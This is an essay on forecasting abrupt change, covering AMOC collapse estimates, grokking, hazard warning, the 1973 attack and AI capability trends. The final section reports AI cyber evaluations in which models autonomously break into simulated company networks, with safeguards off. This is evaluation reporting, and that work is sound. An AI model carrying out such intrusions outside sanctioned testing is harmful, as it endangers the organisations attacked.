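The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm surface water north, where it cools, becomes denser and sinks. The current helps sustain itself because it also brings salt, which makes the northern water denser still. Rising temperatures and melting ice make that water less dense. If the current weakens enough, less salt arrives and the current weakens further. A collapse would severely affect the climate around the North Atlantic.

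Scientists have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004. To get a longer record, *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) used sea temperatures from 1870 to 2020. A weaker current should leave an area of ocean south of Greenland relatively cool, so the paper tracked the current's strength using that area's temperature, after removing seasonal changes and subtracting twice the global average.

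Variance and autocorrelation both rose in this record, and since about 1970 they have been above the range expected from a stable circulation. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen then assumed that conditions had been moving towards a threshold at a steady pace since 1924. In the standard model, the variance shows how far away the threshold is:

remaining distance ∝ (noise strength ÷ variance)²

Suppose the variance doubles in 60 years while the noise stays the same. The remaining distance to collapse has then fallen to a quarter. Since the first three-quarters took 60 years, the last quarter should take 20 at the same rate. For the Atlantic, this kind of extrapolation gave a collapse date of 2057. A second method, which fits the whole record at once, gave 2065, with a 95% range of 2037 to 2109. The range was originally 2025 to 2095, but Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2025) corrected it.

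The useful warning could be short. In their simulations, an observer using a 50-year window of data could reliably detect the rise in variance only from about 60 years before the threshold. In roughly the last 20 years, a random fluctuation could well make the circulation collapse before it reaches the threshold.

### What the critics found

The most serious objection in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse* (Morr, Boers and colleagues, 2026) is that the forecast assumes a tipping point instead of testing for one. The equation that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used has a tipping point whatever numbers go into it. Morr and colleagues tried a slightly more flexible equation that allows a tipping point but doesn't require one. It fitted the temperature record at least as well and projected a smooth weakening with no collapse.

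They then used this second equation to generate 1,000 artificial records in which no collapse was coming. When they applied the original method to these records, it typically predicted a collapse around the middle of this century. Because the method gives much the same date when no collapse is coming, it provides very little evidence for that date.

The 95% range was also too narrow. Such a range should contain the true date in at least 95% of simulated cases. For some simulated circulations, the original procedure's range almost never contained it, and an improved version's range did only 45% of the time. Much of the problem came from a penalty that discouraged certain values of one parameter. Without the penalty, the original procedure gave a range of 2042 to 2834, and the improved version gave 2042 to 5108.

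Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also left out a step in weighting the measurements by area and included places covered by sea ice, where the water stays at freezing point regardless of the current. Once Morr and colleagues corrected both errors, the rises in variance and autocorrelation were no longer significant under the original test.

Finally, the date depends on subtracting twice the global temperature. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen chose this factor to match more direct measurements of the current, but Morr and colleagues could not reproduce the match. Earlier researchers had subtracted the global average once. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen calculated that doing so moves the estimate to 2123, with a range of 2075 to 2288.

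These criticisms make the 2065 date too unreliable to plan around, but they don't show that the circulation is safe. Morr and colleagues accept that it might collapse and may already have become less stable. One of them, Niklas Boers, had reported in 2021 signs that it was losing stability.

### The dispute in 2026

Researchers still disagree about whether the circulation is losing stability, partly because they can't measure it well. Emirzade, Ajagun-Brauns and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre*, tested the usual temperature records in five climate models, where the true strength of the current is known. The records tracked the current's strength poorly and didn't capture changes in its stability. A better statistical combination of sea temperature and salinity tracked strength much more closely, but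 its correlation with recovery rates ranged from 0.18 to 0.74 depending on the model. When they applied their approach to real sea temperatures, they didn't confirm the substantial weakening that the usual records suggest, but they couldn't rule out a loss of stability.

Longer records would help, but collecting them could take centuries. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found warning signals up to 250 years before collapse in a full climate model, after about 550 years of monitoring. Direct measurements of the real current cover little more than 20 years.

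Another difficulty is the speed of warming. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) raised carbon dioxide at three different rates in the same climate model.

| Yearly rise in carbon dioxide (parts per million) | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Still stable at 5.5°C of warming |
| 2.5 | Collapse began at about 2.0°C |
| 5.0 | Collapse began at about 2.0°C |

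The real rate is now about 2.6. In the fast runs, the circulation failed to keep up with a state that would have been stable under slower change. If the real ocean behaves like this, the circulation could collapse without crossing a fixed warming threshold, and the assumption behind the 2065 forecast would be wrong. But this is one model, and the researchers added a large amount of fresh water to the model's North Atlantic to correct its tendency to make the circulation too stable.

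*Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (Baker, Bell and colleagues, 2025), however, found no complete collapse in any of 34 climate models, even under extreme conditions, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept a weakened circulation going. Some of the disagreement is about definitions, since van Westen and colleagues count a lasting change to a very weak circulation as a collapse. The UN's climate panel judged a collapse before 2100 very unlikely in its last full assessment, but *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that the panel was less confident of this than it had been in earlier assessments.

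Some researchers still think a tipping point is getting closer. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) argues this from both observations and models. Others have looked for precursors specific to the Atlantic. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (2024), van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra found that the general statistical signs in a simulated collapse depended on which years they analysed. They instead tracked how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, and concluded that the real circulation is heading towards tipping. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (2026), van Westen and Dijkstra used a more detailed ocean model, in which the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the circulation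 collapsed.

These signs seem more promising because they reflect how the current works, as gas readings reflect rising magma. But they too come from simulations. Lohmann points out that forecasters can check methods for predicting earthquakes or market crashes against past events, whereas nobody has yet observed a climate tipping point caused by human emissions.

### Neural networks in training

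Neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, sometimes change abruptly during training. The best-studied case is grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later, suddenly, learns to handle new ones. Apparently no one has published a test of whether a network recovers more slowly from small disturbances as such a change approaches, though researchers have tested other possible signs.

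*Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) offers the closest thing to a variance signal. It proposes that early oscillations in a network's training error can hint at whether the network will grok later. The aim is to save computing power by stopping runs that look unlikely to succeed. But this pattern appears at the start of training, whereas critical slowing down should strengthen as the change gets closer.

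Several papers from 2026 look for a sign nearer the jump. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* tracks the shape of the loss landscape, which describes how a network's error varies with its internal settings. It compares runs that grok with control runs that lack weight decay, a penalty on large settings. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* treats grokking as a critical transition and proposes a single measure to mark it. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* proposes another predictive measure and cites the 2009 paper by Scheffer and colleagues.

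*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) also describes a change for the worse, in which networks that have learned to handle new examples lose that ability after much more training. Their accuracy on the training examples stays perfect throughout, so anyone watching only that number would miss the collapse. The collapse comes with unusual patterns in the networks' internal settings, which the paper calls correlation traps.

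It isn't clear that critical slowing down should occur in grokking. The theory concerns a system that stays near a steady state while outside conditions slowly worsen, but a network in training keeps changing, often under fixed conditions. Small networks would still be a good place to test the idea, because researchers can train thousands of copies, disturb each one slightly at regular intervals and time its recovery. They can count the copies that never grok as well as those that do. But the results might not hold for the largest AI models, which companies can't afford to train thousands of times.

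## What separates hazards that give usable warning from those that do not

Researchers hoped that critical slowing down would serve as a warning sign for many hazards, but it hasn't yet produced a reliable warning. It may be more useful to ask what the hazards with good warnings have in common. Eight features seem plausible, and each comes with a question that someone could answer without knowing how well forecasters had predicted the hazard.

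- People can measure the dangerous state. Would two teams working separately get roughly the same reading?
- The build-up is slow compared with the response. Is the time from the first clear sign to the harm longer than the time needed to protect people?
- The sign is specific to the event. When the sign appears, does the event usually follow?
- The event's size is settled before it starts. Do large events look different from small ones beforehand?
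- There are many past cases to learn from. Do dozens of records exist, including times when the sign appeared and nothing happened?
- The governing rules stay the same. Does a method that worked on old data keep working on new data?
- The hazard does not react to being watched. Would it behave the same way if nobody published a forecast?
- A known protective action exists, and someone may order it. Can officials name the action, the person and the level of risk in advance?

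Whether a warning is usable depends partly on what people want to do with it. Ten seconds is long enough to get under a table but not to leave a city.

If an event is rare enough, a sign can also be strong evidence for it and still usually be a false alarm. Japan, for example, issues megaquake advisories after earthquakes that make a megaquake about ten times as likely but still very improbable.

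The table applies the eight features to the six hazards covered so far. The hurricane column is about storms that have already formed, and the epidemic column is about diseases that are already spreading. The last column is about a different kind of hazard, the surprise attack on Israel by Egypt and Syria in October 1973.

| | Hurricane | Volcano | Epidemic | Earthquake | Financial crisis | Lake or ocean current | 1973 attack |
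|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning achieved | Days, for the path | Minutes to weeks, with good instruments | Weeks | None before the first shock | Higher odds for years, but no date | Over a year in one lake, nothing reliable for the Atlantic | Ten hours |
| Measurable state | Yes: satellites and aircraft observe it | Mostly: instruments detect moving magma | Partly: many cases go uncounted | No: nobody knows how much stress a fault can bear | Partly: accounts show debts but not expectations | Partly: sensors can track a lake, but Atlantic records are short | Partly: troops were visible, intentions were not |
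| Slow build-up | Mostly: days, though strengthening can take hours | Mostly: weeks at Pinatubo, under an hour at Hekla | Yes: cases take days or weeks to double | No: no clear sign comes before the rupture | Partly: booms last years, runs last days | Partly: slow in the lake, unknown for the Atlantic | Yes: troops gathered for weeks |
| Specific sign | Yes: the storm itself | Partly: about half of such unrest leads to an eruption | Mostly: today's infections cause next week's | No: 5% of earthquakes lead to a larger one | Partly: a crisis follows 36% of red-zone years | No: random swings can look the same | Partly: an exercise looks similar |
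| Size settled beforehand | Unclear: small processes in the core matter | Unclear: no reliable precursor of size | No: people's behaviour changes it | Disputed: slow slip may or may not control it | No: it depends on how far panic spreads | Unclear: several end states are possible | Mostly: the attackers had detailed plans |
| Many past cases | Yes: thousands of storms | Partly: few at most volcanoes | Partly: many flu seasons, few pandemics | Partly: many small ones, few large ones | Partly: 50 crises in one large study | No: nobody has observed a current collapse | No: few comparable wars |
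| Stable rules | Yes: physics | Yes: physics, though volcanoes differ | Partly: viruses evolve and habits change | Yes: physics | No: banks and regulations change | Partly: warming may be too fast for the theory | No: Egypt changed its strategy |
| No reaction to forecasts | Yes: forecasts don't move storms | Yes: magma rises regardless | No: people avoid each other | Yes: faults slip regardless | No: banks and depositors respond | Mostly: only if people cut emissions or restock a lake | No: the attackers spread false information |
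| Action and authority | Yes: officials order evacuations | Mostly: but officials delayed at Nevado del Ruiz | Partly: isolation needs cooperation | Partly: building codes work, evacuation rarely makes sense | Partly: regulators can require capital in advance | Weak: no single body controls emissions | Partly: reserves existed, but authority was unclear |

Earthquakes have two of these features, since they follow fixed physical laws and forecasts don't affect them. They still aren't predictable, so those two features are not enough. Some of the features don't seem necessary either. Scientists had no measurements from any earlier eruption of Pinatubo, but they still warned of the one in 1991. Epidemic forecasts are often useful for a few weeks, even though people change their behaviour when they hear them.

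### Contrasts inside each domain

Hurricanes and earthquakes differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters for warning. Comparisons within one domain are more informative because far more of the other factors stay the same.

Forecasters use the same satellites and aircraft to predict a hurricane's path and its strength, but they predict the path better because the processes that strengthen a hurricane are harder to measure and can act within a day.

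Observatories were better at warning of larger eruptions. A large eruption usually involves more magma, which disturbs more rock as it rises, while Marzocchi and colleagues say that gas-driven eruptions begin quickly. This contrast supports the idea that usable warning depends on whether the signs can be measured and how quickly the hazard develops. It also suggests that forecasters can warn of a large eruption without knowing its size in advance.

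An epidemic's spread is easier to forecast than its emergence because the signs are more specific, not because there is more time to respond. Bundibugyo virus probably spread in Congo for long enough to give people plenty of time to respond, but the first test couldn't detect it, and a few unexplained deaths can have many causes. Once there are thousands of cases, their number is a fairly specific sign of how many will follow in the next week or two.

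Seismologists can forecast aftershocks more usefully than first shocks, although both happen in the same rock and the same seismometers record them. A large earthquake is easy to measure and usually has aftershocks, while nobody has found a comparable sign before a first shock. Aftershocks also continue for weeks, so people have time to act on a forecast by staying out of damaged buildings. But the forecasts give only the odds of a large aftershock.

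In finance, debts build up over years and appear in published accounts. But bank runs also depend on what depositors expect each other to do, which the accounts don't show and which can change within a day, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank.

Measurement is the only feature that favours the more predictable hazard in all five comparisons. Speed favours it in four, and specificity clearly favours it in two, those involving aftershocks and epidemics.

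The other features have weaker support. The argument about size comes mostly from earthquakes, and seismologists still dispute it. The evidence for stable rules comes from human behaviour. For example, Google Flu Trends failed as search habits changed, and a model that fitted Mexico's currency crisis explained almost nothing about Asia's. Having many past cases seems to matter more for judging how good a warning is than for producing one. Researchers could score the alarm at Piton de la Fournaise on 24 eruptions, but the team at Pinatubo had to rely on its understanding of magma. Among the natural hazards, the case for authority rests mainly on Nevado del Ruiz.

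### Two other explanations

Some forecasters clearly succeeded in part because they had more money and better instruments. Volcanoes with the best monitoring equipment had appropriate alerts much more often than the others, and a better-supplied laboratory would probably have detected Ebola in Congo sooner.

But money can't explain why the National Hurricane Center predicts hurricanes' paths better than their wind speeds, since the same staff forecast both. It also doesn't explain why the dense network at Parkfield recorded no usable precursor. Successful forecasting may also attract some of the money, because a government has more reason to buy aircraft for forecasters whose forecasts work. Money seems to help people detect a warning sign only when one exists.

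A more serious objection is that eight features can explain almost any division of seven hazards into those with usable warnings and those without. There are 2⁷, or 128, such divisions. Suppose someone scores each hazard on every feature, takes a weighted sum of the scores, and picks a cut-off. By choosing the eight weights, they could reproduce any of the 128 divisions, provided the hazards' scores differ enough from each other. A formula could therefore fit the table just as well if earthquakes were predictable and hurricanes weren't.

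The five contrasts are a harder test, but still fairly easy to pass by chance. If each contrast were a coin toss, a feature unrelated to warning would favour the more predictable side in all five 1 time in 32. With eight such features, the chance that at least one would do so is about 22%. The contrasts also aren't a random sample.

The better reason to think that measurement and speed matter is that theory predicts it. In the formula for hurricanes, useful lead time depends on the size of the starting error and how quickly errors double. Better measurement reduces the starting error, and errors generally take longer to double in slower hazards. No such formula supports the remaining features. A fair test would be to score hazards that were not used to draw up the list, such as landslides and wildfires, before checking how well people forecast them.

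### The attack of October 1973

People can't always warn of a danger they can measure, as the 1973 attack on Israel shows. Egypt and Syria struck on October 6, during Yom Kippur, and more than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

Israel depended on warning because its army was mostly reservists and it had little territory to fall back on. *Surprise Attack* (Chorev, 1996), a paper by an Israeli colonel, explains that Israel's plans assumed more than 48 hours' notice.

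There were plenty of signs before the 1973 Arab-Israeli War. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) describes a mid-September report that Syria was preparing for war under cover of training. According to a September 29 report, the plan was to attack along an 80 km front with at least four divisions, and brigade commanders already had their orders. On October 4, US intelligence still considered a major war unlikely in the immediate future. An official US review later called the information "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate" and the conclusions wrong. King Hussein of Jordan had also met Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, a few weeks before the war, although Brookings' *Enigma* notes that people still disagree about exactly what he told her.

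### A belief that explained the signs away

Israel's official inquiry into the 1973 surprise attack by Egypt and Syria, the Agranat Commission (1974), put much of the blame for the intelligence failure on a belief known as "the conception". According to this belief, Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to attack Israel's main airfields, and Syria would not start one without Egypt. Intelligence officers therefore explained the Egyptian troops at the Suez Canal as another exercise and the Syrian troops as a defensive deployment.

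Bayes' theorem shows how an innocent explanation can make a warning sign uninformative. If an exercise would bring as many troops to the border as a planned attack, the hit rate equals the false alarm rate, the multiplier is 1, and seeing the troops doesn't change the odds of war. But the commission found that this deployment was larger than any before it. To use invented numbers, suppose that nine in ten attacks would involve a build-up of that size, but only one in ten quiet periods would. The multiplier would then be 9, which would raise a 5% chance of war to 32%. An analyst who treated the build-up as a normal exercise would leave the estimate at 5%.

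The first part of the belief was also out of date. Chorev says that Egypt had stopped waiting for long-range aircraft and decided to hold off Israel's air force with anti-aircraft missiles. President Anwar Sadat could achieve his political aims with a limited attack, without defeating Israel. In December 1972 Zvi Zamir, head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, suggested that Egypt might fight a small war in coordination with Syria, according to Israel State Archives' *December 1972*. But he expected local incidents, not fighting along the whole canal.

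The belief that Egypt would not attack survived partly because it had been right before. Sadat had called 1971 the "year of decisions" and threatened war repeatedly, but no war came. This record was weaker evidence than it looked, because it would have been the same whether Egypt was afraid to attack or just wasn't ready yet.

### The costly alarm in May

An earlier alarm made the problem worse. In April 1973 the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, told ministers of warnings that Egypt and Syria might attack within a month, but he expected the threat to pass, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making*. The army's chief of staff, David Elazar, disagreed and ordered a partial mobilisation in May. No attack followed, and critics called the mobilisation costly and unnecessary. JTA's *Elazar Defends Army's Conduct of War*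 reports that Elazar later acknowledged that intelligence had been right that time.

Chorev says that the episode strengthened leaders' faith in the conception, and cites a historian's view that by October Zeira was more concerned with avoiding another expensive alert than with warning of war. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, says that Elazar had lost credibility and could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. This is fairly weak evidence, because Betts's source is a private communication from another scholar. But it suggests that losing credibility through false alarms is a bigger problem in a small group of officials than among the public, because one person's reputation can decide whether colleagues listen.

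It is also hard to tell whether some alarms are false. *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (Shlaim, 1976) points out that an attacker who loses the advantage of surprise may cancel the attack, which would make a correct warning look wrong. This probably didn't happen in May, since Chorev says the crisis was not part of Sadat's plan.

### How much the deception mattered

Unlike a volcano, an attacker can choose to strike when people least expect it. Chorev lists several reasons for the October date. Many Israeli soldiers would be on leave for Yom Kippur, an election campaign was distracting Israel's leaders, and Egypt and Syria hoped that nobody would expect Muslim countries to start a war during Ramadan.

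Egypt and Syria also manipulated the signs Israel relied on. A later Israeli army investigation found that they knew how much weight Israel gave to whether they feared it, and so supplied large amounts of false information about their fears (BESA Center (2020)). Banks had a similar opportunity to manipulate an indicator when they knew how regulators measured their capital.

The Agranat Commission said that Egypt's supposed exercise had misled the Israeli army. Chorev concludes that Israel mostly deceived itself. Both could be right, because false information works best when it supports what its target already believes. But the true reports that arrived before the war were too detailed for the deception to be the main explanation. Israeli and American analysts saw those reports and misread them.

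### Ten hours' notice

The warning that finally changed minds came from Ashraf Marwan, a spy and close adviser to Sadat, who met Zamir in London on the night before the attack. Zamir's message reached Meir at about 4 a.m. and said the attack would begin early that evening. Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973* says the message changed the official estimate from "low probability" to near certainty.

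The message gave about ten hours' notice, roughly a fifth of what Israel's plans required. Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War* reports that mobilisation did not begin until about five hours later. The army expected the attack at 6 p.m., but it came at 2 p.m., when the first reservists were just reaching their bases.

The commission thought that Elazar should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of that week and a large one by Friday morning, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. This is essentially the cost-loss rule. Mobilisation is expensive, but an army that needs two days to assemble can't wait until an attack is nearly certain.

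Israel's confidence in its warning system had also made it less prepared. Zeira had promised enough notice for an orderly mobilisation, but the commission found no basis for such an absolute promise. Because commanders relied on this promise, they had no detailed plan for the regular army alone to hold off a surprise attack on both fronts. Marzocchi and colleagues similarly worry that people may use the existence of a volcanic forecast as an excuse not to reduce their risk in other ways.

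### Why surprise keeps happening

The best-known theory of surprise attack comes from the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*. It distinguishes signals, which point to the coming event, from noise, which points elsewhere. Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, the evidence was split among US agencies, and other reports pointed to an attack on Siberia or farther south. Secrecy rules also kept some information from people who needed it. The book's foreword also includes a warning about "a poverty of expectations", meaning an obsession with a few familiar dangers.

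History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* says that before Pearl Harbor, false alarms had lowered America's guard, and US planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it couldn't win. In 1973, many analysts likewise doubted that Egypt would start a war it couldn't win.

But in Israel, one military intelligence branch evaluated the reports for the whole government, so scattered information can't have been the main problem. Ministers had no rival assessment to compare with the branch's, which the commission considered a serious weakness. Gathering the signals in one place may solve the problem Wohlstetter described, but it also makes one group's mistake more dangerous.

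Betts doubts that any reorganisation can solve both problems. If analysts always assume the worst, the country will either be on constant alert or start ignoring them. If an organisation appoints someone to argue against the majority, colleagues may come to see that person's objections as routine and stop taking them seriously. Betts also argues that leaders often dismiss correct warnings, so improving the analysis isn't enough.

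Betts repeats a story about a researcher at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Colleagues predicted war every year, and the researcher denied it each time and was "only wrong twice". The researcher was therefore right about 96% of the time but missed both world wars. A critic of Finley's tornado forecasts made the same point about a forecaster who always says "no tornado", who would usually be right but would miss every tornado.

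Betts's title says that intelligence failures are inevitable, but that doesn't mean every particular failure is. It seems clear that Israel could have noticed that the conception depended on Egypt's need for aircraft, and asked what Egypt could do without them. Shlaim is more moderate, and examines reforms that might make surprise less common while accepting that none can eliminate it.

Some officials prefer to respond only to what an enemy can do, because troops and missiles are easier to measure than intentions. But a capable neighbour may never attack, so a country that always responded to capabilities would have to keep its army mobilised. Analysts can also misjudge capabilities. Chorev says Israel paid little attention to Sadat's threats because it assumed Egypt could not successfully cross the Suez Canal.

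### Warning without authority to act

Even a correct warning achieves little if the person who receives it can't act. On October 5, Elazar put the regular army on high alert even though intelligence considered war very unlikely (INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*). The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, approved the alert but not a call-up of reserves. The next morning, Meir and Dayan rejected Elazar's proposal for a pre-emptive air strike because they feared the diplomatic consequences. But Meir ordered a full mobilisation that morning, and the commission praised her for it.

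The commission also found that nobody had clearly defined how the government, the defence minister and the chief of staff should share authority. This ambiguity matters more when warning time is short, because officials may use up that time working out who should decide. Unclear authority probably wasn't the main cause of the delay before October 6, since ministers would have had little reason to overrule intelligence officers who kept telling them war was unlikely.

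Volcano scientists can estimate the probability of an eruption, but a mayor has to decide whether to evacuate. Marzocchi and colleagues point out that the probability at which a mayor should act depends on costs and values as well as on the volcano, so science alone cannot set it. They want scientists and officials to write down everyone's responsibilities before a crisis and test them in exercises. In 2025 they said no such protocols were in place.

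They also argue that a decision made under uncertainty should be judged on what people knew at the time, whatever happens afterwards. By that standard, Elazar may have been right to mobilise in May even though no war followed. Blaming officials for every false alarm encourages them to wait for certainty, which may come too late.

One solution is to choose a trigger in advance. Japan issues its northern megaquake advisory when an earthquake of a certain size strikes in a certain area, so officials don't have to debate whether to issue it. But a fixed rule can miss an unusual case, and it is less useful against an enemy. An attacker that knew how many divisions would trigger a mobilisation could stay just below that number, or exceed it repeatedly until its neighbour could no longer afford to mobilise.

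## AI capabilities: how far growth in ability can be seen coming

Researchers can measure AI models' abilities much better than seismologists can measure the stress on a fault. They can give each new model the same tests as the last one, and the scores have risen fairly steadily for years. Yet in 2026 models passed some of the best tests much sooner than the people running the tests expected. Forecasting is difficult partly because a steady trend gives little idea of when a model will first manage a particular dangerous task.

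### Three measures of the build-up

The simplest measure is the computing power that companies use to train a model. A rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters (internal settings) and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the number of operations used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Many companies no longer publish these numbers, so outsiders have to guess. An error of a factor of two is equivalent to about half a year of growth.

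Computing power predicts a model's average error in guessing the next token very well. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast this error for GPT-4 from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power. But nobody can tell from the error alone whether a model could break into a company's network.

A second approach combines many tests into one index. The Epoch Capabilities Index, launched in 2025, gives each model an ability A and each test a difficulty D:

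expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

The parameter s measures how sharply a test separates strong models from weak ones. When models start getting everything right on an old test, harder tests replace it, and scores from models that took both keep the scale consistent. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In late 2025 it estimated that the best models had gained about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 a year before that. The index is good for spotting changes in the pace of progress, but because it averages over dozens of tests, it can hide a jump in one dangerous skill.

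METR, a research non-profit, instead measures the length of the tasks a model can do. It times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + t ÷ h)

A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by the time a person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of one hour would succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. A time horizon is easier to interpret than an index score, though some short tasks are hard for models and some long ones are easy.

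### How wide the error bars are

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. After revising its tasks in January, METR (2026) acknowledged that relatively few were still too hard for the latest models. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." If horizons double about every four months, going from 5 to 66 hours would take more than a year.

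The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same method to cybersecurity, but with a stricter standard of 80% success. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, experts were timed on just over a third of the tasks, and the other times are estimates. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

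Estimates of doubling time are more reliable than estimates of any one model's horizon. The institute estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out each earlier model in turn. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, made a separate estimate with ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

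| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, cyber tasks since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks, made in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus, cyber tasks since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks since late 2024, made in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| AISI's calculation from METR's data, software tasks since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

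All the estimates for recent years are between four and six months, which is good evidence that progress sped up around 2024. But a forecaster in November 2025 who relied on the institute's estimate would have expected about half the growth that the February estimate implied. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

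### Why steady progress can look sudden

Suppose a model has to get all 20 steps of a task right. If the steps are equally hard and independent, its chance of finishing the task is its success rate per step raised to the 20th power.

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing all 20 | Average steps before the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 4 |
| 90% | 12% | 8 |
| 95% | 36% | 12 |
| 98% | 67% | 16 |
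| 99% | 82% | 18 |

Recording only finished tasks would show almost no ability at 80% and a capable model at 95%, while counting steps would show a much steadier climb from 4 to 12.

A dispute over "emergent abilities" in 2022 and 2023 was largely about whether scoring methods made gradual improvement look sudden. Jason Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One example was three-digit addition, which small models almost never got right before accuracy rose suddenly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial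 credit in the usual way. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted how many digits of an arithmetic answer were wrong, the improvement was smooth.

Later work partly supported both sides. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues showed in 2024 that results from weaker models could predict many supposedly emergent abilities. But Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that, even with smoother scoring, performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until a model's training error fell below a threshold. Charlie Snell and colleagues had some success predicting such thresholds by giving small models extra training on the task. At best, this worked for models trained with four times as much computing power as the small ones, which is roughly a year ahead at the usual rate of growth in computing power.

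Better scoring can give earlier warning, but it doesn't make the danger gradual. In a 20-step attack, the attacker may do no harm until the last step and then steal everything. Hurricane forecasters have a similar problem with storms that intensify rapidly.

### The simulated networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without help. The first range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The institute estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. The steps fall into nine milestones, which let researchers score partial progress (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

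In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. The ability seemed to appear suddenly if only finished attacks were counted, but the previous best model was already completing half the steps on average.

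Step counts were an imperfect guide to how often a model would finish, however. If all the steps were equally hard, a model averaging 16 steps would finish about 22% of the time, and one averaging 22 would finish about 46% of the time. The actual rates were zero and 30%, which suggests that a few difficult steps stopped most runs. A forecaster would need to know which steps a model fails as well as how many it passes.

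The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave the results on December 1. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) adds the times and costs.

| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
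|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%, so this wasn't luck. But the test was easier than a real attack. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The network also had no cloud systems or real users. These conditions make it uncertain how the models would do against a well-defended company. They probably don't explain why both Astra models succeeded and Sol failed, though Sol might have succeeded with more time or a larger budget.

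Other tests showed a smaller difference between Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The security company Irregular gave both models challenges on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the hardest group. On a separate test of complete attacks, the average rose from 27% to 59%. These are large gains for one new generation of models, but on none of these tests did the models go from always failing to always succeeding. The difficulty of Zero Energy may simply have fallen between the abilities of the two models.

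### Could the trend have predicted it?

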